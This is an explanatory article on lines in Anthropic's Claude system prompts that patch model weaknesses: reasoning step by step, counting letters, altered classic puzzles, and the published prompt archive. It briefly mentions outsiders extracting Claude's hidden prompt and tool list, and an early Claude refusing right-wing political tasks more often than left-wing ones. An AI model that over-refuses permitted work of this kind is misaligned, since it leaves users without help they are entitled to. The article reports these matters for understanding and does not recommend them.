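# Instructions in Claude's System Prompts That Patch Known Weaknesses

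## What Claude's system prompt is and how Anthropic publishes it

Claude is a family of large language models from the American company Anthropic. Most people use it as a chat assistant, on the website claude.ai or in the desktop and mobile apps. Developers can also use an API to send text to Claude from their own software and receive its answers. In the chat apps, Anthropic places a text called the system prompt before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave.

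Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the main part of Claude's system prompt, called the core system prompt. Much of it is rules of conduct and facts about Anthropic's products. Other lines are patches, which are instructions aimed at one observed weakness of the model. Anthropic has written patches against miscounting the letters of a word, overlooking a changed condition in a famous riddle, inventing citations and opening replies with "Certainly!". It later dropped several of them, and the dates of those changes are easier to establish than the reasons.

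### The system prompt and post-training

A system prompt works because the model reads it again at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, explains that the API is stateless, so the developer's software sends the whole exchange again with each new message, except when using a beta feature that stores a conversation for a few minutes. Instructions in a separate system field apply from the first turn. When a user sends a tenth message, the model receives the system prompt, the nine earlier messages with their answers, and the new message, and bases its reply on all of it.

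According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the parts of a request always come in the same order, with descriptions of tools (outside functions the model can call, such as web search) first, then the system prompt, then the conversation. Anthropic's servers can store the processed opening of a request and reuse it, which makes the next request cheaper, but only if the text matches byte for byte. If one sentence is added to the system prompt, the servers have to process the system prompt and everything after it again.

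Each line of the prompt also takes up room in every chat, including the many where it is irrelevant. In May 2025, the technology writer Drew Breunig examined a full Claude prompt that Ásgeir Thor Johnson had extracted from the model. It was 16,739 words long, compared with 2,218 for the prompt of OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT. Nearly 80% of Claude's prompt concerned tools.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Post-training then shapes how it answers by changing its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, does this. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them by several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely.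 A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the same model snapshot (one fixed set of trained weights) can behave differently under two prompts, and deleting an instruction removes its effect.

The same OpenAI document shows that a system prompt can be changed faster than a model. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which softened much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Training a new model is harder than restoring an old one because it requires data, training runs and testing before release. OpenAI had issued only five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year.

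A change made through training reaches everyone who uses the new model, while a change to the system prompt in Claude's apps does not reach developers on the API, who write their own system prompts or use none. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 over the API which model it was. It said it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but gave no version. In the apps, the system prompt supplies the exact name.

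An instruction that is quick to write can still do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy in Claude Code, its programming assistant. It added a line to the product's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality before the line went out on April 16. After users complained of worse results, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, deleting prompt lines to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. Prompt changes can be reversed within days, as this one was, but the first tests had missed the damage from an instruction that seemed unrelated to coding ability.

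### Askell's reasons for patching by prompt

Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher who has written much of Claude's prompt, has given the fullest explanation of why Anthropic corrects a model in this way. In March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 models, she posted the system prompt on Twitter with commentary on its lines. Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, noted the thread at the time, and the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2024), in *What makes Claude Claude?*, reproduced its text. Askell gave two reasons for having a system prompt. It supplies "live" information such as the date, and it lets Anthropic "tweak behaviors until the next finetune" (a further round of training), which implies that a correction in the prompt is provisional from the start.

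The commentary ties lines in the prompt to faults that Anthropic had seen. An instruction to answer simple questions concisely was meant to stop Claude rambling. Another told Claude to help with tasks expressing widely held views, even where it disagreed. Anthropic had found Claude somewhat more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones, though both were within ordinary political debate. A line against stereotyping mentioned majority groups because Claude was worse at recognizing harmful stereotypes of them.

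Two other lines corrected problems caused by the prompt itself. The instruction on political views could lead Claude to treat both sides as reasonable on questions where Anthropic thought they were not, so another sentence countered that tendency. The prompt ended by telling Claude not to mention its contents unless they were pertinent, because without that line Claude brought up its instructions at every opportunity. Askell said the line was not meant to keep the prompt secret, since extracting a system prompt is trivial.

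Askell returned to the subject in a November 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* includes alongside the interview with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Askell said that a system prompt is easy to revise, so Anthropic can often use it to patch problems in a trained model, and called this a "less robust but faster" way of solving them. Anthropic learns of faults from user feedback, staff who work with the models, online complaints and Askell's own testing, which runs to thousands of trial messages.

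Askell also warned against taking the wording at face value. A line may forbid a habit absolutely even though Anthropic would not mind seeing it occasionally. The strong wording is meant to reduce the habit from 20 or 30 percent of replies to perhaps a couple of percent. A "never" in capital letters is therefore weak evidence of how serious a fault was or how often it occurred. Askell gave these figures in conversation to illustrate the point, and Anthropic has not published measurements behind them.

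A patch can also move from the prompt into the model's weights. Askell said that Anthropic could "distill" any behavior a system prompt produces back into the model, because it can use the prompt to generate training data. Roughly, Anthropic would run the model with the instruction, collect the answers, and train the model to give similar answers without it. Askell did not say how often Anthropic does this. The only removal discussed in the interview was that of the "Certainly" ban, which came after changes in training had made the habit rarer.

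In June 2026, Anthropic was still using the system prompt for such repairs, including for problems more serious than verbal habits. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, it reported that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It said updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with these issues. Developers using the API did not receive those updates.

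### What counts as a patch

One way to tell whether an instruction patches a weakness is to ask whether a model that did the task well unaided would still need it. If Claude counted letters reliably, it would not need a line on how to count them. Anthropic's rules against helping to build weapons and on sexual content involving minors are policy rules. They state what Anthropic permits, and a more capable model needs them at least as much as a weaker one. A more capable model would also still need product information, since it could not know the names of products launched after its training ended.

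Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt text of November 9, 2026, places background facts, safety rules and style corrections close together. It lists the current models and explains that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for some weeks in June because of US export controls, which the model could not otherwise know. It forbids detailed help with weapons however the user frames the request. It also patches Claude's style by telling it to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

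Some lines can be identified as patches with more certainty than others. Occasionally Anthropic states the fault outright, as in the November 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which includes the sentence "Sometimes Claude can accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles" (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, 2026). Askell has explained other lines. The purpose of the rest has to be inferred from their wording, and two outside readers have been influential in interpreting them.

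In May 2025, Breunig called such lines "hotfixes", the software term for small, urgent repairs made between regular releases. Breunig's examples included the instructions on counting letters and on classic puzzles, which Breunig said were written to defeat well-known ways of tripping up a language model, and a statement of who had won the US presidency. Breunig also asked whether Anthropic added fixes one at a time or in tested batches, and whether it ever rewrote the prompt from scratch. Sixteen months later, Breunig (2026) kept to the same reading in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, supposing that the prompt banned "honestly" because the habit of using it was hard to train out or because someone reported it too late.

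Also in May 2025, Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which make readers suspect that someone once did what the sign forbids. On this view, a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did before Anthropic told it not to.

Askell's account supports both of them for many of the lines on style and reasoning. But the comparison goes too far as a general rule, because a new instruction may follow a lawsuit instead of a fault in the model. Willison himself later described a long new passage on copyright in the Fable 5.1 prompt, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). The passage appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence.

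Some instructions are borderline cases. The Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude not to agree with a user that self-harm helps. This is plainly policy, but Breunig also read it as an extra measure against a trained tendency to please people, which post-training had presumably not removed. The instructions on counting, puzzles and citations are easier to classify, since nobody would want errors in those tasks under any policy.

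### The published archive

Anthropic began publishing a log of its core system prompts on August 26, 2024. Alex Albert, then the company's head of developer relations, announced it in a post that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reproduces. Albert wrote that the company would log changes to the default prompts on claude.ai and in the mobile apps, and that these prompts do not affect the API. The first entries covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Anthropic Release Notes* that all three were dated July 12, 2024.

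The archive therefore omits earlier prompts, including Askell's Claude 3 prompt of March 4, 2024. The July entry for Claude 3 Opus contains two instructions that the March prompt lacks. One tells Claude to say that it cannot open links or videos. The other tells it to warn users that it may "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, when asked about very obscure subjects. Anthropic probably added both in the four months between. For any instruction already present in July 2024, the archive shows only the latest date at which Anthropic could have introduced it. The July entry for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, has neither instruction, so Anthropic was already writing different prompts for different models.

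Until at least the spring of 2026, the archive was one very long page, arranged by model, with the full text of each prompt under its date and the changes between versions in bold. On September 2, 2026, Willison found that Anthropic had split it into an index and a page for each model. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) explains that the new pages mark changes with asterisks. Willison keeps a copy of the archive in which software lines up successive prompts and checks daily for new ones. This makes it much easier to find dropped instructions, which appear in one published prompt but not in the next one compared.

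Anthropic sometimes publishes new prompts for models it has already released. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out with a prompt dated October 15, 2025 and received another on January 18, 2026. Anthropic revised the Opus 4 prompt twice. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), it revised the Opus 4.7 prompt on November 9, 2026, after it had released several newer models.

Few other AI companies publish their system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI developers, found that xAI also published prompts for its Grok assistant, a practice it began after two unauthorized changes to them. The institute found no such practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

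Anthropic's record also has large gaps. The index page, Anthropic's *System prompts*, now states that for current models the archive shows one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish. An earlier wording of the page did not mention this. The number of chats that use the published version is unknown. An instruction missing from the archive may therefore still be in use in an unpublished version.

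The archive also leaves out tool descriptions and the instructions for using the tools. Willison counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for web search alone in a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt. A token is a chunk of text, often several letters long, that a model reads and writes as one unit. A year later, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) got Claude to list 23 tools whose descriptions Anthropic still had not published. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work.

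A case from September 2026 shows how this can mislead readers. The published Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned the tool for doing so, so a reader of the archive would have concluded that Anthropic had withdrawn the instruction. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, he got a description of detailed rules for ending chats and an explanation that they came from a separate block of text that Anthropic adds after the core prompt when the feature is on. Models don't always describe their own instructions accurately, but this answer is consistent with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

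### The Claude models in order

Claude model names combine a size and a generation number. Haiku models are the smallest and fastest, Sonnet models are larger, and Opus models are larger still. In June 2026 Anthropic added Fable, a tier above Opus. Anthropic has sometimes put the number before the size, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are the same model.

| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 family, including Opus 3 and Haiku 3 |
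| July 12, 2024 | First archive entries, including Sonnet 3.5 |
| October 2024 | New version of Sonnet 3.5 |
| Late 2024 | Haiku 3.5 |
| February 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| October 15, 2025 | Haiku 4.5 |
| November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 |
| February 17, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 |
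| May 28, 2026 | Opus 4.8 |
| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 |
| July 24, 2026 | Opus 5 |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 |
| By November 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

Most people can no longer test many of the older models. Anthropic withdrew Opus 3 from the API in January 2026, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 in February, and Haiku 3 in April, according to its release notes for developers, *Claude Platform* (2026). Researchers can apply for continued access to some of them. Anyone else who wants to know how Sonnet 3.7 counted letters without its patch has to rely on tests run while it was available.

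## The instruction to reason step by step

The patch with the widest reach was an instruction in Anthropic's prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to work through a maths problem, a logic problem "or other problem benefiting from systematic thinking" step by step before giving a final answer. Language models often get a problem wrong if they answer at once, even when they could solve it by writing out the working. Anthropic kept the sentence unchanged in all four published versions of the Sonnet 3.5 prompt, from July 12 to November 22, 2024, but left it out of the Sonnet 3.7 prompt of February 24, 2025.

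Users already knew to add an instruction to reason step by step to their own questions as a remedy. When Anthropic first published its prompts, Willison (2024) pointed out that the company had included this instruction in the system prompt.

Anthropic did not give every model this instruction. The Opus 3 and Haiku 3 prompts of July 2024 lack it, though each is only a paragraph long. The Haiku 3.5 prompt of October 2024 also lacks it, even though that prompt is much longer and repeats Sonnet's warning about invented citations word for word. The reason may be speed, since Anthropic presented Haiku as its fast model. *Let Claude think (chain of thought prompting) to increase performance*, an Anthropic guide for developers, warns that longer output can slow replies. The instruction is not evidence that Sonnet 3.5 reasoned worse than the others, because Anthropic then called Sonnet 3.5 its most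 intelligent model.

### Why written steps help

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through the same fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. This limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing the next token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites a 2024 theoretical result that such models need written intermediate steps to solve inherently sequential problems, where each operation depends on the result of the one before. Once the model has written a step down, it can read the result when producing later tokens instead of working it out again.

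*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a word problem that shows the difference. Someone pours 10 liters of orange drink, two-thirds water, into 15 liters of pineapple drink, three-fifths water, but spills one liter of the orange drink while pouring. How much water is in the 24-liter mixture?

- The spill leaves 10 − 1 = 9 liters of orange drink.
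- Its water is 9 × 2/3 = 6 liters.
- The water in the pineapple drink is 15 × 3/5 = 9 liters.
- Together they hold 6 + 9 = 15 liters.

A model that begins its reply with the answer has to do all of this before it writes a word, while one that writes the steps first only has to add 6 and 9 at the end, when both numbers are already in the text.

The researchers gave the problem to two small models with no instructions. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, wrote the steps first and reached 15. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, opened with "16 liters", then calculated the correct 15, went through several muddled steps and returned to 16. The researchers had picked the problem to show this contrast, and Llama sometimes reasoned well on others, but the example explains why Anthropic's sentence specified steps *before* the final answer. Steps written afterwards can't change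 an answer the model has already given, and in this case they ended up supporting the wrong one.

### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought prompting, and two papers from 2022 made it famous. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model worked through a new problem in the same way. Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped even without examples. According to the textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the generic sentence often helped less than examples written for the task, and at first both methods worked only in sufficiently large models.

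*To CoT or not to CoT?* analyzed more than 100 papers on step-by-step reasoning and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The gains were large for mathematics and logic and much smaller for other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Anthropic's instruction named mathematics and logic problems, where the evidence for the technique was strongest.

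Developers then began to train models to reason step by step, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that makes successful responses more likely. Attempts that include careful reasoning succeed more often, so the model learns to write out its reasoning without being told. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 with introducing this kind of training and DeepSeek-R1 with bringing it to models whose weights anyone can download.

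Anthropic's equivalent, extended thinking, arrived with Sonnet 3.7 on the same day that the old instruction disappeared. When a user switched it on, Claude reasoned at length before replying. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) stresses that the mode uses the same model and gives it more time. On problems from a US mathematics competition, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of thinking tokens doubled.

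Extended thinking made an instruction to reason step by step largely unnecessary. In its advice on moving prompts to Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic told developers who used extended thinking to start by deleting all such guidance, because the model was designed to think well without it.

### What the instruction still adds

The best recent test measures the benefit of reasoning separately from the benefit of asking for it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (November 2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues tested 36 models in three conditions. In the first, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the second, they asked for only the final answer. In the third, they forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left it no room to reason.

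Many models ignored the request in the second condition. The main panel of 29 open-weight models gave answers longer than 16 tokens to 43% of the questions on each of two mathematics tests. Even when the researchers told them not to show working "under any circumstances", they did so a third of the time on grade-school problems. Some of the long answers only restated the question, but well over half of those in mathematics contained real reasoning. The models did this more often on questions that other models found hard.

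The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a Chinese commercial flagship that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. The table shows how much more accurate it was when instructed to reason step by step than when it gave each kind of direct answer.

| Test | Gain over requested answers (points) | Gain over forced answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 2.7 | 16.0 |
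| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1.4 | 6.1 |

On the competition problems, reasoning raised the score by 16 points, but the instruction added only 2.7 because the model usually reasoned without it. Even when asked for only the answer, the model gave long responses to 79% of those questions, compared with 39% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instruction helped more.

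Chat app users rarely forbid Claude to show its working, so even 2.7 points may overstate what a line in the system prompt would add. When Ariel and colleagues left out any mention of working, almost all the panel's answers to the grade-school problems exceeded the 16-token limit.

Pushkin and colleagues compared accuracy with and without "Let's think step by step" on the same grade-school test. With the instruction, Llama rose from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral gained much less, from 83.8% to 86.1%, because training specifically for mathematics had already removed most of the instruction's benefit. Qwen2.5, a general model that its developer had improved for reasoning, rose by the same amount as Mathstral, from 88.6% to 90.9%. The paper appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2024, so they are closer to Sonnet 3.5's generation than to current systems, though all three are small.

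Worked examples, the original 2022 method, now made results worse. With examples from the dataset in its prompt, Mathstral scored at most 74.2%, almost ten points lower than with no help. The researchers think the examples distracted the model by making it copy an unfamiliar style.

Wording can still change how much a reasoning model thinks. In a 2026 test by the software company Raindrop, adding "think hard" to the user's message raised the total output of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 212 to 320 tokens at the lowest effort setting, and from 283 to 422 at the highest. These token counts don't show whether the answers improved.

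### Whether training absorbed the instruction

In June 2025, Breunig (2025) compared the prompts for Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4 and concluded that reinforcement learning had almost certainly replaced the hotfixes missing from the Claude 4 prompt. Anthropic dropped the step-by-step line one model earlier, but it looks like an even better example, since Anthropic released a trained replacement the same day.

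However, many users did not get the replacement. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the new model was available on every plan, but only paying customers could use extended thinking. Free users therefore lost the instruction and got nothing visible in return.

Anthropic's advice to developers also didn't call for deleting the instruction to reason step by step when extended thinking was off. The company said that prompts used this way generally needed no changes except removing wording tailored to older models, such as instructions about verbosity. For tasks that needed only a little thinking, below the mode's minimum of 1,024 tokens, Anthropic recommended turning the mode off and asking for the steps in the prompt, as before.

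One possible explanation is that Sonnet 3.7 already wrote out its working in standard mode. Anthropic called that mode an upgraded version of Sonnet 3.5, and the tests of other companies' models make such a habit plausible. Another possible explanation is that using one prompt for everyone was convenient. The archive has a single prompt for Sonnet 3.7, which mentions extended thinking as something only some users can turn on. If free and paying users shared that prompt, Anthropic may have written it to suit extended thinking and accepted a small loss for users without it.

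A wish for shorter replies could also have played a part, since the new prompt told Claude to give the shortest answer it could. But the Sonnet 3.5 prompts of July to October 2024 contained both a request for concise answers and the instruction to reason.

Anthropic also kept some narrower instructions of the same kind in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt, where Claude was still told to think step by step when counting words or letters and to quote the conditions of a classic puzzle before solving it. Neither instruction would have been necessary if training had taught Claude to slow down whenever a task required it. The general instruction depended on Claude recognizing that a problem needed systematic thought, and counting the letters in a word looks easy. So training may have taught Claude to reason step by step on problems that look like mathematics, but not on some others that need it.

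Later prompts, including the Opus 4.7 prompt as recently as April 2026, had Claude recommend "encouraging step-by-step reasoning" to people who wanted advice on writing prompts, but this is weak evidence that the model itself needed such encouragement in the apps. The same list of tips had appeared in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt of October 2024, so it may have been carried over from one version to the next. The tip also remained useful to developers, because Opus 4.7 does not think before answering on the API unless they turn thinking on.

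Training had probably made the instruction mostly unnecessary by February 2025, though for free users this conclusion is based on analogy with other models. Settling the question would require testing Sonnet 3.7 in standard mode with and without the instruction, which has been hard to do since Anthropic withdrew the model from the API.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that thinking is always on in the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and that they adjust how much they think to suit the question. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still thought when told to answer directly. Anthropic now describes asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when thinking is off, and warns that some models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning.

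## Counting letters and words

Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in ordinary words, especially the r's in "strawberry". From October 2024, Anthropic's prompts told Claude to count letters by numbering each one. The first Claude 4 prompts, in May 2025, left this instruction out.

### Why letters are hard to count

Before the model receives a message, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers, which don't show that the first token contains one r and the third contains two. Some tokenizers keep a common word whole, but that word's single number doesn't show its letters either.

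A model can still learn how words are spelled, because its training text includes material such as dictionaries and spelling lessons. But knowing the spelling may not be enough to answer immediately. To reply "3", the model has to recall the letters in all three tokens of "strawberry", find one r in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry", and add them up before it writes anything. If it overlooked the r in "str", it would answer 2.

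Numbering the letters spreads this work over many tokens, for the same reason that written steps help with arithmetic.

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The r's in "strawberry" are at positions 3, 8 and 9, so there are three. When the model writes the letters separately, each is usually its own token, and the model can check them one by one. Numbering them also keeps a running total, since the model only has to write 7 after 6. The model can still misspell the word. If it wrote "strawbery", it would number nine letters and find two r's, but the user could see the mistake.

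The method works less well for long texts because a single slip spoils the count. Suppose a model copies and numbers each item correctly 99.9% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance of getting through *n* items without a slip is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 99% for the ten letters of "strawberry", about 61% for the words of a 500-word essay, and about 5% for the essay's characters, which might number 3,000. The 99.9% is an illustration, but any constant error rate has the same effect. Numbering all 3,000 characters would also take at least 6,000 tokens if each character and each number took one.

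A short computer program avoids both problems because it goes through the characters themselves. The model only has to write the program and give it the right text.

### How the wording changed

In its Sonnet 3.5 prompts of July and September 2024, Anthropic told Claude to work through problems step by step but gave no instruction about counting. It added one on October 22, 2024, in the prompt for the new version of Sonnet 3.5, and kept the same wording in November. The archive doesn't show whether the new version counted worse than the old one or whether Anthropic was responding to a fault in both.

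| Prompt | Instruction for counting | Long texts | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, July and September 2024 | None | None | 0 |
| Sonnet 3.5, October and November 2024 | Write a number after each requested item | Offer an approximation and explain what an accurate count would take | 87 |
| Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | Think step by step and number each item before answering | No exception | 46 |
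| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 2025 | None | None | 0 |

The October instruction began with the statement that Claude "can only count specific words, letters, and characters accurately" if it tags each requested item with a number. To count the r's in "strawberry", Claude would write out the word and put 1, 2 and 3 after the r's, and the last number would be the answer. The prompt reserved this method for small counts but did not define "small".

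The February 2025 instruction gave only the procedure and no longer mentioned the weakness. It required Claude to number each word, letter or character. For "strawberry", this could mean numbering all ten letters and then picking out the r's. Like the instruction to reason step by step, it required Claude to do the working before giving the answer.

The new wording also lacked the exception for long texts. Taken literally, it required Claude to number every character of an essay if a user asked for a character count, even though another instruction in the same prompt was to give the shortest answer possible. Anthropic may have relied on Claude not to follow the wording literally in such an absurd case.

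The instruction remained in use until shortly before Claude 4. Breunig found the February wording in the full prompt Johnson had extracted and explained it as a hedge against questions such as how many r's are in "raspberry". Willison (2025) quoted the same lines on May 8, two weeks before Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

Anthropic published 18 system prompts between May 2025 and April 2026, for models from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, and none of them contains a counting instruction. The passages on tone and formatting in the Opus 5 prompt, dated November 9, 2026, do not contain one either.

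### Two prompts for Haiku 3.5

Anthropic gives two prompts for Haiku 3.5, both dated October 22, 2024, one for chats with text only and one for chats with text and images. The text-only prompt has no counting instruction. The other has a third wording of the instruction, only 27 words long, which tells Claude to write out each word, letter or character and tag it "in order to maintain accuracy".

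The second prompt can't date from October 2024, because it describes Sonnet 3.7, released four months later, as the most intelligent Claude model. The text-only prompt also seems to have been edited later, since it links to support pages at claude.com, while Anthropic's other prompts still used anthropic.com addresses in August 2025. The entry is therefore poor evidence of what Haiku's prompt contained in October 2024.

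The second prompt also has much in common with the one for Sonnet 3.7, including the same instruction on classic puzzles, word for word, and the same advice against hackneyed imagery in poems. Anthropic probably adapted a prompt from the Sonnet 3.7 period for Haiku and kept the counting patch. If Anthropic had meant to fix Haiku's counting, it would more likely have added the patch to the text-only prompt as well, since counting letters doesn't require an image.

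The two prompts also give different dates for the model's last knowledge update, July 2024 in the text-only version and the start of December 2024 in the other. If both prompts ran on the same model snapshot, at least one date is wrong, which again suggests that Anthropic reused text without adapting all of it.

A patch can spread this way to an older model without retraining, and without anyone testing whether that model needs it. Whether Haiku 3.5 received the instruction could depend on which of the two prompts a chat used, even if its ability to count was the same in both.

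### Whether Claude 4 still needed the line

In October 2025, Willison noticed that the instruction was in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt but not in those for Claude 4 and later models. He inferred that Claude 4 was the first model for which Anthropic hadn't felt the need to include it.

The absence of the counting line is weak evidence by itself that a model counts well. The Sonnet 3.5 prompts of July and September 2024 didn't have it either, and in the next one Anthropic wrote that Claude could count accurately only with number tags. Anthropic probably had not yet written the patch, since it is unlikely that the first version of Sonnet 3.5 counted well and its successor lost the ability.

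Removing an instruction is better evidence that a model doesn't need it than never having included it, but the counting instruction was one of many that disappeared together. The first Sonnet 4 prompt also lacked Sonnet 3.7's advice on poetry, its rule against correcting a user's terminology and its instruction to reply in the user's language. Anthropic may have judged each of these unnecessary, or it may have rewritten the prompt and restored only the instructions that testing showed were needed.

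Someone replying to Willison suggested that Anthropic might have wanted the space for other instructions. The line's 46 words made up less than 0.3% of the full prompt Breunig examined, so removing it would have saved very little space. Ten weeks after releasing Claude 4, Anthropic added several long paragraphs about topics such as role play and users' mental health to its prompts, so it was evidently willing to make them longer.

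The instruction could also have moved to one of the unpublished tool blocks that Willison described, where advice to count with code would fit. The published Opus 4.7 prompt tells Claude to carry out checks by "running the analysis tool or working through test cases manually", though it doesn't mention counting.

The prompts don't record Claude's answers, so they can't show how well Claude 4 counted. A direct test would give Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 the same words, with and without the counting instruction. The words would have to be unfamiliar, because a model could have memorized the answer for "strawberry", and the same answer is also right for "raspberry".

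Such a test would also need to separate three ways of answering:

- If Sonnet 4 counted correctly when it had to answer at once, training would have improved what it can do without written steps.
- If it succeeded only after writing out the letters, but did so unprompted, training would have taught it the habit that the instruction used to supply.
- If it succeeded only by running code, a tool would have replaced the patch, and the model could still fail in chats where that tool was off.

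Anthropic could reasonably have dropped the line in any of these cases, so Willison's inference about the company's judgment may be right even if Claude 4 was no better at counting letters unaided. The second case seems the most likely, given how often recent models write out their reasoning without being asked, but that evidence comes mainly from mathematics and may not apply to counting letters. In Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, thinking is always on, so the model can at least number the letters before it replies.

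## Altered versions of classic puzzles

A language model can fail an easy puzzle because the puzzle resembles a famous one. The famous version appeared many times in the model's training data, usually with its solution. When a user changes one condition, the model may still give the memorized solution, even if the change makes it wrong. Researchers call this recitation, in contrast to reasoning from the conditions the user stated. Unlike miscounting letters, this error has little to do with tokens, because the model can read the changed word.

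From October 2024 until the release of Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic addressed this weakness by instructing Claude to quote a puzzle's conditions from the user's message. Researchers have since found that newer Claude models still get many altered puzzles wrong, at least when they answer briefly.

### One changed word in the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant faces three doors, one hiding a car and two hiding goats. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Switching doubles the chance of winning, though many people think it makes no difference. The first pick is right one time in three. Whenever it is wrong, the host has to open the only other door with a goat, so the car is behind the remaining door. Switching therefore wins two times in three.

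Suppose a user presents the Monty Hall problem with "three transparent doors" and "a contestant who wants the car", but leaves the rest unchanged. A model that recites the standard answer would recommend switching, and might add an explanation of the two-thirds chance that is correct for the original puzzle. Quoting the conditions one by one leads to the answer that the contestant should stay, because they could see the car and would have picked its door at the start.

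| Condition quoted from the message | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| "three transparent doors" | The contestant can see the car before choosing |
| "a contestant who wants the car" | The contestant will choose the car's door |
| "picks door 1" | The car is behind door 1 |
| "opens door 3 to reveal a goat" | The contestant learns nothing new |
| "offers a switch to door 2" | Switching would exchange the car for a goat |

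The contestant should stay, because switching now has no chance of winning, compared with two-thirds in the original puzzle. The standard argument for switching assumes that the contestant doesn't know where the car is, and the word "transparent" removes that assumption. Everything else matches the famous puzzle. Breunig wrote that a model makes this mistake because it matches the edited puzzle to the common one and misses the edit.

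### How Anthropic worded the instruction

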